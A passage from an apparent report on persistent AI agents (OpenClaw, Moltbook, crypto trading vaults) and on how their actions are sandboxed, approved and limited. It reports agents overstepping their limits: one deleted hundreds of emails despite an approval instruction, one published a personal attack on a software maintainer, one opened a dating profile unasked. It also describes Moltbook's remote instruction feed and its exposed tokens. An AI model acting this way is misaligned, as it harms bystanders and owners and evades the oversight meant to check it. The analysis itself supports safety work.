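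The study also names changeable identities as the recurring cause of flaws across the whole channel layer, but 22 of the 35 advisories belong to the other classes, and the study does not classify the 84 that researchers added by April. An advisory also does not show that anyone exploited the flaw. OpenClaw was famous and its code was public, which attracts people who look for flaws, so the totals do not show that it was less secure than a program nobody had examined.

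Another 77 advisories concerned the rules that decide which shell commands may run. Many arose because the software judged a command by its text, although the same operation can be written in many ways. Code enforced the limit, but it recognised only some forms of the operations it was supposed to block.

### Designs that isolate the agent by default

Other projects rely more on limiting what an agent can do once someone has access to it. NanoClaw runs its agents in containers by default, so an owner has to choose to give them more access to the computer, whereas an OpenClaw owner has to choose to restrict it.

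According to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026), NemoClaw, Nvidia's distribution of OpenClaw, runs the agent in a sandbox with rules about files and about which internet addresses it may contact. The initial list of allowed addresses includes Nvidia's and Anthropic's model services, the code host GitHub and Telegram. If the agent tries to reach any other address, the software intercepts the request and the operator decides whether to allow it. These rules enforce limits on destinations but not on content, so they would not stop the agent from sending a Telegram message to the wrong person.

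OpenAI, which employs OpenClaw's creator, also sandboxes the persistent agents it runs internally. It combines this with automatic review of actions, separate identities for agents, and monitoring.

OpenClaw leaves its own agents less confined partly because it is meant for one trusted operator on one machine. In its March security policy, it justified the missing sandbox by arguing that a program running commands for an owner crosses no boundary if the owner may already run any command on the computer. Isolation also gets in the way of the jobs people install the program for, such as tidying a real folder or controlling a real browser. Finally, the project wants owners to decide how confined their agents are. It declined to change the default for shell commands on the principle, stated in its *Safer Than YOLO*, that it should protect people "without taking away operator choice".

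The first of these reasons is the weakest, because it shows only that the owner can be trusted with the computer. The model chooses the commands, and the project tells owners to assume that the model can be manipulated. The argument from choice depends on how well the owner understands the choice. A programmer who installed the first version from a command line probably understood what an unrestricted shell was. Many of the newcomers for whom version 2.0 simplified set-up will keep the default without knowing they had a choice. Isolation does get in the way of useful work, though, and an owner who has to open the sandbox for every useful task may soon leave it open.

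### The argument for human approval

Isolation limits where an agent can act, but the agent can still make a serious mistake in a message it is allowed to send to someone it is allowed to contact. The usual safeguard is to have a person approve the action before the agent takes it.

The argument has two premises. The first is that some actions can't be undone. A calendar entry can be changed back, but a colleague can't unread an email, and a completed cryptocurrency transfer normally can't be reversed. The second is that models will sometimes choose such actions when they shouldn't, whatever their instructions. Few people dispute either premise, and Yue's experience supports the second.

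Enforced rules cannot catch all of an agent's mistakes. A rule can restrict the agent to messaging its owner's brother, but it can't establish whether the agent opened the right receipt, because that depends on facts the rule does not contain. This problem applies to most correspondence. It applies less to payments, where a cap on the amount limits the loss even if the agent chooses poorly.

Finally, the argument assumes that the owner can recognise the mistake in time and will actually look. If all of this is true, the harness should hold irreversible actions until the owner has approved them. Critics dispute the last premise, arguing that people cannot review everything an agent does and that someone who has approved forty harmless requests will approve the next one without reading it. They also object that the agent sits idle while it waits, which defeats the purpose of having it work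 overnight. OpenClaw similarly describes asking a human first as "noisy for busy agents".

By May 2026 OpenClaw was testing auto mode, a compromise for handling shell commands. Commands that match the owner's rules run at once. A second model reviews the others and may let a low-risk command run once. Anything unclear or riskier goes to the owner, who can reply from Slack, Telegram or iMessage. A one-time approval from the owner covers only that exact command, and the harness rejects the command if anything changes afterwards.

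Auto mode would reduce interruptions, but a command approved only by the second model still runs without a person checking it. That model receives the command, its working folder and some technical details, but not the owner's original request. It can assess whether deleting a folder looks dangerous, but has little basis for assessing whether the owner wanted it deleted. If nobody is available to answer, the outcome depends on a fallback setting. If that setting permits the command, it could run without the owner's approval while they are asleep.

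Review may also be a much smaller task than the objection assumes, because not everything an agent does needs it. In a 21-day trading deployment, agents traded through 3,505 vaults, smart contracts that hold a user's funds and let an agent use them only in permitted ways. An agent that was active throughout made about 6,000 decisions, or 286 a day, and most led to no trade. All the agents together took about 300,000 actions on the blockchain, an average of 86 per vault, or about four a day.

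| What the owner reviews | Number in 21 days | Number per day | Time per day at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision of a continuously active agent | 6,000 | 286 | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| Every onchain action, average vault | 86 | 4 | 2 minutes |

Hardly anyone would keep up the first routine for three weeks, but many people could manage the second. The comparison makes approval look somewhat easier than it is, because the decision count comes from an agent that never paused, while the average number of actions covers every vault, including any active for only part of the time. But even an agent that traded ten times as often as the average would take only about 20 minutes of its owner's day.

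Even four approval requests a day can arrive at bad times. A reply to a colleague can usually wait until morning, but a sale during a price fall may be worthless by then. An owner could require approval only for large trades and cap the daily total of small ones, which would limit how much the agent can spend unattended.

Requiring approval for actions also does not prevent mistakes of inaction. If the agent wrongly decides to do nothing while a holding loses its value, it sends no request for the owner to review.

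## What unattended agents have done on messaging platforms

People mostly ask these agents to do routine office work. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists managing calendars and reminders, summarizing emails, monitoring programming sessions, and posting to personal websites and newsletters.

Many of these jobs barely count as unattended action. If an agent summarises the morning's email badly, the mistake affects only the agent's owner, who can read the original messages. Customer replies and lead generation (finding and contacting possible customers) are riskier because the agent's messages go to strangers. Small businesses and freelancers have used OpenClaw to research prospects, audit their websites and record the findings in a customer database. An owner can correct the database later, but can't take back a first email that offers the wrong product. If an agent on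 a support channel promises a refund that the company doesn't give, the customer has that promise in writing.

Much of the evidence about what unattended agents have done comes from their owners, and some of it is hard to check. *Agents Unleashed* mentions a user who had his agent build other agents and, within a week, woke to a phone call from it. He claimed it had registered a phone number and connected a voice service on its own, then waited until morning to call. The article also reports cost overruns, but states that agents can be "immensely useful" while people are still finding good uses for them.

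### Nearly four months with a research agent

*Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (Alzahrani, 2026) is a longer and less eventful record, covering 115 days from 31 January to 25 May 2026. Alzahrani, a physician at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia, ran OpenClaw on a rented server and wrote to it through Discord. The agent could use files, code repositories, scheduled jobs and outside services, and it helped with manuscripts, teaching, software and administration.

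The agent was active on at least 96 of those days. Its logs contain 8,059 user messages, about 70 per day of the study, and 23,710 agent messages, nearly three per user message. Including tool results and other events, the logs contain 75,671 records, about nine per user message.

Alzahrani may have typed fewer than the reported seventy messages a day. The study counts user messages as human input, but OpenClaw's heartbeats also arrive as user messages. If the log included them, they could account for many of the seventy.

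The logs are also incomplete. They hold 18,596 tool results but only 2,385 separate tool calls, although every result answers a call.

Alzahrani did not find that the agent needed less human input over the 115 days. As it accumulated notes and procedures, it took on more kinds of work. Its notes record 482 finished or delivered items, about five per active day. Spending was roughly $1,961, which Alzahrani had not yet checked against invoices. The count of items is based on keywords, and nobody systematically counted work that failed or that Alzahrani abandoned.

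The errors named in the study are mundane and include duplicate messages, a wrong identifier for a scholarly article and a broken software release. The notes contain 889 entries about failures, checks, corrections and new rules, but that total includes successful checks as well as failures, so it isn't an error rate. Alzahrani added rules on credentials, citations and outside actions, and kept control of public-facing decisions, so the agent was fairly closely supervised. This account comes from Alzahrani, who built the agent, used it and analysed the results.

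### A dating profile for Jack Luo

The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes the experience of Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California. Luo wanted to explore what OpenClaw could do, so he told his agent to join Moltbook, a social network for agents, and other platforms. He later found that the agent had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners on people's behalf, and was screening potential dates.

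According to the profile, Luo would build you a custom AI tool and then "take you on a midnight ride to watch the city lights". Luo said he was looking for love, but that the profile didn't show who he really was.

Luo named one platform in his instruction and left the others open, so joining a dating site arguably fell within it. But he had not specified dating, what the profile should contain or whom the agent should consider. The agent evidently had enough access to open the account without asking him. According to Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, the site let agents swipe, match, message and tip. The agent could therefore have started a conversation with a stranger before Luo knew he had a profile. Luo had no match when AFP spoke to him, and AFP did not report whether he stopped the screening or removed the profile.

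AFP also found a popular profile named June Wu that used photographs of June Chong, a Malaysian model who had no AI agent and did not use dating apps. Chun thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account that used her pictures. If so, a person chose to impersonate Chong and used the agent to do it. The OECD database entry *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) nevertheless attributes the fake profile to OpenClaw, in a summary marked as AI-generated.

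### The deleted emails

Summer Yue's agent, by contrast, broke an explicit instruction to get her approval before archiving or deleting anything. Yue directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, before this happened she had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files.

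She had prepared more carefully than most owners would, but her only safeguard was a written instruction. The agent already had permission to delete emails, so when compaction dropped the instruction, nothing else prevented it from deleting them. It deleted hundreds of emails before she reached the computer and killed its processes.

Afterwards the agent apologised and reported that it had saved a rule in its memory requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting, but this rule was again only a written instruction.

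### An attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In the same month, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh pieced together what had happened from the agent's public activity and an anonymous statement by its operator.

The agent had submitted a small change meant to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires human involvement in new code, and because he had set the task aside for beginners to learn on. The agent then researched him, wrote a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, published it on its own blog and linked to it from the code discussion.

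According to the operator, the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator told it to schedule its own reminders, respond to comments and blog frequently, so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". By this account, nobody asked for an attack, but the operator let the agent publish without review and discouraged it from checking first.

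The agent's SOUL.md file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", along with an instruction not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared, so the agent may have written them itself.

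The operator had run the agent in a sandboxed virtual machine with separate accounts. This protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh, because the agent published its attack on a blog it was supposed to use. An enforced limit that held each post for approval could have prevented the attack if the operator had read the post and objected.

Nobody intervened in time. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online, and the operator told it only, "you should act more professional". The agent ran for another six days before the operator came forward. Shambaugh asked for it to be shut down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

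Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. He found that the account had been active day and night for 59 hours, with the attack eight hours in, which makes it unlikely that a person did all the work. But a single message from the operator could have prompted the attack, and no private logs have been made public. The operator's denial is also garbled, with one line reading "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", apparently with a "not" missing.

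The post persuaded some people. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then published an article that attributed quotations made up by AI to him, and later withdrew the article.

### Moltbook and its open database

MJ Rathbun's operator said the agent had also spent some time on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where agents could post, comment and vote while people watched. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete. Agents also posted about security, memory and cryptocurrency, and produced a lot of spam.

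*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) explains that an OpenClaw agent joins Moltbook by installing a skill. The skill includes an instruction to add a job to the agent's heartbeat checklist, which is to fetch a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow the instructions in it. An owner who installs the skill therefore lets Moltbook's operators write part of the agent's routine and change it later without asking.

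In Moltbook's first few days, outsiders could also take over agents' accounts. The security company Wiz found that a configuration error had left Moltbook's database open to anyone on the internet. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database contained access tokens for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which included keys to other services. Anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent. Outsiders could also alter existing posts, which Wiz confirmed by changing one. Moltbook closed the last gap on 1 February, a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted it. Posts from before then may not have come from the agents named on them.

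The database listed only 17,000 owners for the 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents each. Wiz concluded that the network was largely humans operating fleets of bots. This ratio is a poor guide to who wrote the posts, because most registered agents never posted. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only 20,894 agents with at least one post by 2 February, not many more than the number of owners. Moltbook's inability to check whether a post came from an agent is better evidence of human involvement, because it meant a person could submit a post themselves.

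### Whose choice was a post?

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to look for human influence. A heartbeat wakes an agent at regular intervals, while a person may prompt it at any moment. Li scored each account with at least five posts by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Three gaps of four hours give a score of 0, while gaps of one, one and ten hours give a score slightly above 1.

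Li classed 15.3 per cent of 9,838 accounts as autonomous because they scored below 0.5, and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced because they scored above 1. The rest were ambiguous. Li also traced six viral themes to the accounts that started them and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four themes came from accounts with irregular timing, one followed the platform's own suggestions, and one was mixed.

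The method probably misses many unattended agents. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time has an expected score of √(1 − p). If it posts at half its wake-ups, it scores about 0.7 and counts as ambiguous, even though no person is involved. It would have to post at more than three quarters of its wake-ups to count as autonomous. If the agent runs on a computer that sleeps at night, its timing would be even more irregular.

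Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown after the database flaw came to light, which forced owners to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This suggests that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but an attentive owner can still leave the writing to the agent. Promotional wording and details of the owner's account showed no significant association with timing. Li interprets this as evidence that these measures capture different kinds of human influence, but timing may also be a weak sign of human influence. Shambaugh cites the study as estimating that 54 per cent of Moltbook's activity came from humans masquerading as bots, a stronger claim than the measurements support.

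An owner can also shape a post without prompting it. Luo and colleagues compared 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter accounts on 43 features of topic, values, mood and style. Agents resembled their owners more than they resembled random users, even when they had no public description to set their character. The researchers suggest that the agents picked up these traits from everyday conversations and files.

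Moltbook's instructions also strongly influenced what agents did. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 1.3 million posts with changes in the site's instruction files over 40 days. Daily posts fell by half after the site redesigned its heartbeat file in March. Agents mostly ignored advice to upvote good posts until the site made it an explicit step in the checklist. They also seemed to converse more out of routine than interest, since 91.4 per cent of authors never returned to their own threads and half of first comments arrived within 55 seconds.

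*MoltNet* (2026) found that agents posted more after a post had received many upvotes, which looks like a response to reward. But an owner who notices a popular post may also ask for more like it. A screenshot doesn't include the prompts and files that preceded a post, so a researcher would need the session transcript to establish what the agent chose.

*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) found that activity on Moltbook peaked in the second week and that many agents tried the site and never came back. Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March, according to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026).

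### How common such incidents are

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often unattended agents do something their owners did not want. The OECD's incident monitor draws on press reports and does not count agents that ran without trouble. Its summaries can also be misleading. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes the agent as ignoring a safety rule, but Yue's explanation was that compaction had removed the rule from its prompt. In the two-week laboratory study on Discord and email, covered in a later section, researchers tested agents deliberately, so its results don't show how often such problems occur in everyday use either.

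The known cases are also unrepresentative. Yue's deleted emails made news partly because of her job, while an owner who loses a dozen messages may tell nobody or never notice. Successes are even less visible, since newspapers have little reason to report on an agent that keeps a calendar in order for months. Press coverage therefore probably makes typical use look more dramatic than it is and leaves out many small failures.

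Luo and colleagues found that 34.6 per cent of the agents they studied had revealed sensitive information about their owners on Moltbook, such as details of the owners' work, health or finances, that was not in the agents' public descriptions. A language model identified the disclosures in posts from the site's first week. Owners had connected these agents to a public forum, so the figure can't be applied to an agent that only sorts mail. The disclosures occurred in ordinary use, without an attacker having to extract them.

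## How an agent holds funds and places an order

An agent can trade only if its owner gives it some way to move money. The owner may give it the key to a whole crypto wallet or only the right to make certain trades.

### Tokens, keys and settlement

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. It records who holds tokens, which are units of value such as ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum network, and USDC. The issuer of USDC redeems it for dollars. Tokens belong to an address on the ledger, and anyone who has the address's private key, a secret number, can spend them. A wallet program uses the key to sign a transaction, and the network checks the signature. The signature doesn't show whether a person, a trading bot or a language model chose the transaction.

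A trade settles when the tokens change hands. Settlement onchain, meaning on the blockchain itself, is usually final. A bank can sometimes recall a mistaken payment because banks control their customers' accounts and cooperate with each other. A blockchain normally has no operator with that authority, so the owner gets the tokens back only if the recipient signs a new transaction returning them. The issuer of USDC can freeze its tokens, and an exchange may block an account that receives stolen tokens, but an owner can't count on either.

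A mistaken swap, which exchanges one token for another, usually does less damage than a mistaken transfer. The owner can swap back at the current price, losing only the fees and any loss from price changes, whereas a transfer to a stranger leaves the owner with nothing in exchange.

Prices can also move between a program's request for a quote and the swap's settlement, and a large order moves the price by itself. The difference between the quoted price and the final price is called slippage, and traders normally set a maximum. One sample request from ElizaOS is to exchange 100 USDC for DAI, another dollar token, with 0.5 per cent slippage. At a quote of 100 DAI, the swap should go through only if it delivers at least 99.5. Otherwise it fails and the trader keeps the USDC.

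### From a private key to a vault

| What the agent holds | What it can do | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A wallet's private key | Send or swap everything in the wallet and sign any other transaction | The amount in the wallet |
| An exchange API key with withdrawal rights | Trade and send funds out of the account | The account's balance and the exchange's own withdrawal limits |
| An exchange API key without withdrawal rights | Trade within the account | The account's balance |
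| Permission to operate a vault | Make the trades that the contract permits | The vault's balance and the contract's rules |

An ordinary private key can't be made read-only or given a daily limit, and an owner who suspects that someone has copied it can't cancel it. The only remedy is to move the tokens to a new address before the thief can take them.

An exchange, by contrast, holds its customers' tokens and keeps their balances in its own database, so it can give each API key its own permissions and revoke the key later. HyperFun's software trades through the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. According to its documentation, an administrator registers a separate key for the agent, which can then use every trading function, but only the administrator can withdraw funds. Hyperliquid doesn't allow HyperFun to delete the registration, however, so HyperFun revokes a key by blocking it with a check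 in its own contract.

An agent whose key lacks withdrawal rights can't send the money to the wrong person, but it can still lose all of it by trading badly. A thief who gets the key can't withdraw the funds either, but may be able to profit by forcing the account into bad trades.

A vault can be more selective because its rules are code in a smart contract. The contract can reject trades in certain tokens or above a certain size, even if the agent's key has signed them.

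### How ElizaOS carries out a swap

ElizaOS, the harness behind many of the crypto agents of late 2024, uses the first of these arrangements. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) describes how it handles each message in three stages. For example, an owner might write "Swap 100 USDC for ETH on Base". Base is a blockchain network that the exchange Coinbase started.

First, pieces of code called providers gather information for the prompt, such as the wallet's balances, token prices and the conversation so far. ElizaOS runs them in a fixed order and combines the results. A developer can mark a provider as dynamic so that it fetches new data each time, but the harness leaves dynamic providers out unless the developer asks for them. A careless set-up could therefore give the model an old price or none.

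The model then selects an action, ElizaOS's term for something the agent can do, in this case a token swap. Each action has a validation function, which checks whether the action can run in the current situation, and a handler, which carries it out. For a swap, the handler finds a route through one or more exchanges, signs the transaction with the wallet's key, sends it and reports whether the swap succeeded.

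Evaluators run last, after the model has responded, so they can't stop a bad swap. They extract facts from the exchange, such as a preference the owner mentioned, and store them for later prompts, which can help the agent learn from the bad swap.

ElizaOS's core contains no trading code, so an ElizaOS agent may not be able to trade. Yu and colleagues count more than 90 optional plugins, some of which let an agent make swaps on particular blockchains. A deployed agent's configuration is usually private, and its wallet's public record doesn't show whether the software or a person started a trade.

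The plugin for Ethereum and similar networks requires the wallet's private key. According to ElizaOS's *EVM Plugin*, it can make swaps, send funds to any address, deploy new contracts and carry out any other kind of transaction. The plugin has no spending limits, and "any action the LLM selects will execute". The documentation advises owners to configure the agent's character carefully, which means relying on a written instruction. Its advice to use a dedicated wallet with limited funds is more dependable, because the agent can't spend more than the wallet holds.

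The harness enables this plugin automatically once the owner enters a key for Alchemy, a company that supplies blockchain data. The agent still can't sign anything without the private key, but an owner who enters both keys gives it all these powers without choosing them individually.

### Trading skills for OpenClaw

OpenClaw agents can get similar abilities by installing a skill. Base publishes a guide that shows new users how to install OpenClaw and set up a working agent that buys live price data and swaps tokens.

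PolyClaw, a skill from the blockchain infrastructure company Chainstack, connects OpenClaw to Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. A YES token pays a dollar if the event happens, and a NO token pays a dollar if it doesn't. According to Chainstack, the owner puts a wallet's private key in OpenClaw's configuration file, along with keys for a blockchain connection and a language model. The owner can then type a request such as "Buy $50 YES" in a chat.

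The skill buys in two steps. To get two YES tokens at 65 cents each, it first pays two dollars into Polymarket's contract, which issues two YES and two NO tokens. It then sells the NO tokens for 35 cents each and recovers 70 cents, so the owner has paid $1.30 for the two YES tokens. As in the overnight example, one step can succeed without the other. Chainstack warns that Polymarket's servers reject orders from many internet addresses. If they reject the sale after the first step, the owner still holds two YES and two NO tokens, which together pay two dollars whatever the outcome, so the owner hasn't lost the money but doesn't have the bet they asked for.

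Before the first trade, the owner must also submit six "approval" transactions. On a blockchain, an approval is a standing permission for a contract to move tokens out of a wallet, not a review of any trade. Polymarket's contracts need this permission to take payment.

In Chainstack's example, the owner asks the agent for a list of opportunities, then names the bet and the amount, so the owner approves each purchase. But the key stays in the configuration file, and a scheduled job could tell the agent to use the same skill to find and place bets overnight. Chainstack notes that nobody has audited the code for security. It tells owners to keep only small sums in the wallet and to withdraw funds regularly.

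ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for skills, scans its listings and warns about some of the trading skills. It flags *PolyClaw Pro* for "sensitive or high-impact capabilities". ClawHub's *Polymarket Trader* notes that another skill uses a wallet's private key, although that skill's listing doesn't declare one. According to the scan, a trading skill needs such a key, but the listing should disclose it because an owner may otherwise install the skill without realising what it will use. These skills may have few users. skills.sh's *PolyClaw* (2026), an entry in one directory of skills, shows only 101 installations, though people may also have installed it from elsewhere.

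Some trading tools keep the key away from the code that prepares the order. Base documents one for Avantis, an exchange for perpetuals (futures contracts without an expiry date). The Avantis service constructs the order, and the wallet must sign it separately. An owner could require confirmation before the wallet signs. If the wallet signs whatever the agent passes to it, the separation protects the key from theft but doesn't prevent a bad trade.

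### The vaults of DX Terminal Pro

DX Terminal Pro limited its agents much more tightly. DXRG (2026), the company that built it, promoted it as a 21-day contest on Base, starting on 24 February 2026, in which agents would trade real money and humans could not trade. Users put ETH into 3,505 vaults, and the agents traded 12 newly created memecoins, tokens whose value depends mostly on attention.

In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, a study of the event, DXRG researchers Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report that the software that traded for an agent held only an "operator" role in the user's vault. It could submit swaps on Uniswap, a set of contracts that exchange tokens from shared pools, but it could not withdraw funds, change the settings or strategies, transfer ownership or call any other contract.

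Owners could add money, withdraw uninvested ETH, change their instructions, pause the agent or close the vault, but they couldn't buy or sell a particular token themselves. An owner who disliked one holding had to either instruct the agent to sell it or use the vault's liquidation controls.

Owners also set two enforced limits. One capped each trade at between 5 and 100 per cent of the available ETH, and the other capped slippage at between 0.1 and 50 per cent. The trade cap did not limit total spending. Even under the strictest cap, an agent that spent 5 per cent of its remaining ETH on every run would have spent just over half after 14 purchases. The agents ran 12 to 15 times an hour, so this could take about an hour.

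The vault also couldn't prevent losses from permitted trades. Every swap cost 2.3 per cent in fees, so buying a token and selling it at an unchanged price lost about 4.5 per cent of the money. The contract would have allowed fifteen such round trips with the whole balance, which would have lost half of it.

An owner could accidentally undo the protection by giving a personal agent the wallet's private key. The *dx-terminal-pro* skill let a personal agent, such as one running on OpenClaw, manage a vault. An automated audit, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *dx-terminal-pro* (2026), rated the skill high-risk because it requested the wallet's raw private key and could withdraw ETH from the vault. The contract would have blocked a withdrawal by DXRG's operator, but it would have allowed one by an agent using the owner's key.

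### One order from settings to settlement

Suppose a vault in DX Terminal Pro holds 1 ETH. Its owner has capped each trade at 20 per cent, set the slippage limit at 2 per cent and written a high-priority strategy for FEET, one of the 12 tokens: "Buy FEET if it falls 10 per cent in an hour." When that happens, the order goes through these stages.

| Stage | What happens | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | The owner saves the limits and the strategy onchain | The contract refuses settings outside the permitted range and too many active strategies |
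| Prompt | The harness reads the latest settings and adds prices, holdings and recent decisions | The harness takes the strategy from the onchain record, so an old version doesn't replace it |
| Tool call | The model requests a purchase of FEET with 15 per cent of the ETH | The harness rejects anything except a well-formed request to buy, sell or observe |
| Validation | The harness compares the request with the vault's balance and limits | It rejects tokens outside the list, unaffordable amounts and trades that exceed the limits |
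| Submission | The operator submits a swap of 0.15 ETH | The vault's contract refuses anything from the operator except a permitted swap |
| Settlement | Uniswap exchanges the ETH for FEET | The swap fails if it would deliver less than the minimum |

If the quote is 100,000 FEET, the minimum is 98,000. A swap that would deliver less than the minimum fails, and the ETH stays in the vault. The harness then links the owner's settings, the prompt, the model's reasoning, the request and the result in one record, so a researcher can trace a bad trade to the stage that caused it.

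If the model had tried to spend 30 per cent, the validation stage would have rejected the request before it reached the blockchain. DXRG also stated the cap in the model's prompt.

Barton and colleagues list no check for whether FEET fell by 10 per cent in an hour. The model has to calculate that from the prices in the prompt. If it uses the daily change instead of the hourly one, it can request a trade that breaks the owner's strategy but passes every check.

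### What the 99.9 per cent counts

Barton and colleagues report that 99.9 per cent of "policy-valid submitted transactions" settled. This figure covers only requests that had passed validation and been submitted to the blockchain; they count malformed and rejected requests separately.

If the agents request 1,000 trades, the harness rejects 300, and 699 of the remaining 700 settle, the settlement rate is 99.9 per cent, even though 301 requests failed. A purchase that settles and then loses all its value also counts as a success. A high settlement rate is good evidence that the last part of the system worked, since transactions can fail for many technical reasons, but it doesn't measure how well the model chose its trades.

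The study reports the same percentage for a separate test. DXRG had models construct ordinary swaps on Ethereum and measured how many both succeeded and matched the request. Claude 4 scored 87 per cent in May 2025, and Claude 4.6 scored 96 per cent in March 2026. With a harness like DX Terminal Pro's, the result rose to 99.9 per cent. This test comes closer to measuring the model's part in an order, but DXRG ran it internally, not in the live market.

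### What brokers and exchanges offer

By late 2026, owners no longer needed to handle private keys to let an agent trade. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that the American broker Robinhood launched its own agents in September and lets customers choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. Customers can ask for a simple share purchase or describe an options trading strategy.

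The controls resemble those of a vault, but the broker enforces them. According to 卜's *睡着觉也能炒股？*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a Robinhood agent can use only the money in a separate account, and the customer can cap the size of each trade. By default, the customer must also approve every trade, so the agent trades unattended only if the customer changes that setting. Robinhood has announced a feature called Loops that would repeat a strategy, including overnight, but with the approval setting on, overnight trades would presumably wait until the customer woke up and approved them.

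Robinhood had already let technical users connect outside AI assistants in May. It reports that customers have since opened more than 150,000 accounts for agents, which together perform almost 30 million actions a day. That is about 200 actions a day per account, far too many to be mostly trades for ordinary investors. Many are probably requests for prices and other data, so the figure is a poor measure of how much money agents move.

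Crypto exchanges have gone further in letting agents trade with borrowed money. EconoTimes' *Armstrong Highlights Coinbase Agent Trading for Perpetual Contracts* (2026) describes how Coinbase customers can connect a language model of their choice to an agent that places orders for perpetuals. PrimeXBT (2026), a broker registered in Saint Lucia, announced in November that customers could connect ChatGPT and Claude to their trading accounts. Ang's *Who's trading your crypto?* (2026) reports that Alex Svanevik, chief executive of the blockchain analytics company Nansen, expects trading through agents to be the norm by 2028. His forecast comes from within the industry, and the launches so far are better evidence of what companies offer than of how many customers want it.

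Walt, a crypto app inside Telegram, added agents in October. Daodu (2026) explains in *You Can Now Let ChatGPT or Claude Trade Crypto Futures for You* that customers can connect ChatGPT, Claude or a Telegram assistant called Mira. The agent trades from a dedicated account that the customer funds, but can't withdraw or transfer anything. Walt leaves order execution off at first, so the agent can research the market but can't trade until the customer turns execution on. Robinhood's default lets the agent propose a trade and wait for an answer.

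Walt's agents trade perpetuals, usually with borrowed money, so a ban on withdrawals protects less than it seems to. Robinhood plans to allow up to ten times leverage on its own bitcoin and ether perpetuals, which would let a customer who puts up $1,000 control a position worth $10,000. A 10 per cent price move against the customer would wipe out the $1,000, and the exchange would normally close, or liquidate, the position shortly before that point. Daodu notes that exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of leveraged crypto positions on a single day in October 2025. An agent that was barred from withdrawing money could still have lost its whole balance that day on one permitted trade.

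## How users' instructions turn into trades

A trade can pass every check in DX Terminal Pro and still not be what the owner wanted. The fullest evidence on how models carry out owners' instructions comes from DXRG, which built DX Terminal Pro and later a second trading system. Its researchers wrote both papers about the two systems. They decided what to measure, worked largely from internal logs and have a commercial interest in trading agents. They also report many unflattering results and list three earlier findings they had to retract, which makes the papers more credible than most of the industry's claims, but nobody outside the company has repeated the analysis.

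### Two systems with the same sliders

Owners in DX Terminal Pro steered their agents with five sliders, each running from 1 to 5. The sliders covered how often to trade, how much risk to take, how much to spend per trade, how long to hold and how widely to spread the money. Owners could also write strategies in their own words, with a priority and an expiry date. The harness turned both the slider settings and the strategies into written instructions in the model's prompt.

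The second system, DXAP, has the same five sliders. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) compares the two systems.

| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Period studied | 21 days in February and March 2026 | 8 June to 15 August 2026 |
| Agents | 3,505 vaults | 500 to 599 in all, 91 to 117 active at once |
| Money | Real ETH | Mostly paper accounts of $10,000, with some real money |
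| Market | 12 memecoins | About 100 perpetuals on Hyperliquid |
| Model | Qwen3-235B in every vault | Mostly qwen3.7-plus |
| Turns | About every five minutes | Every 15 minutes to four hours, or when a trigger set by the agent fires |

A paper account holds pretend money, and the software records each trade at the live market price without sending it to the exchange. DXAP's simulation left out slippage and funding, the regular payments that holders of perpetuals make to each other. It also liquidated losing positions about twice as late as Hyperliquid would have. DXAP is therefore better evidence of what agents chose to do than of what those choices would have cost.

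### What went wrong before launch

DXRG revised the prompt for DX Terminal Pro 24 times in roughly three weeks. It ran groups of about 2,000 test agents and replayed 3,000 saved situations, so that the researchers could change the prompt while prices, holdings and settings stayed the same. They then had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, label 4,900 reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it acts. These labels show the reasons the agents cited, which may differ from what produced their decisions.

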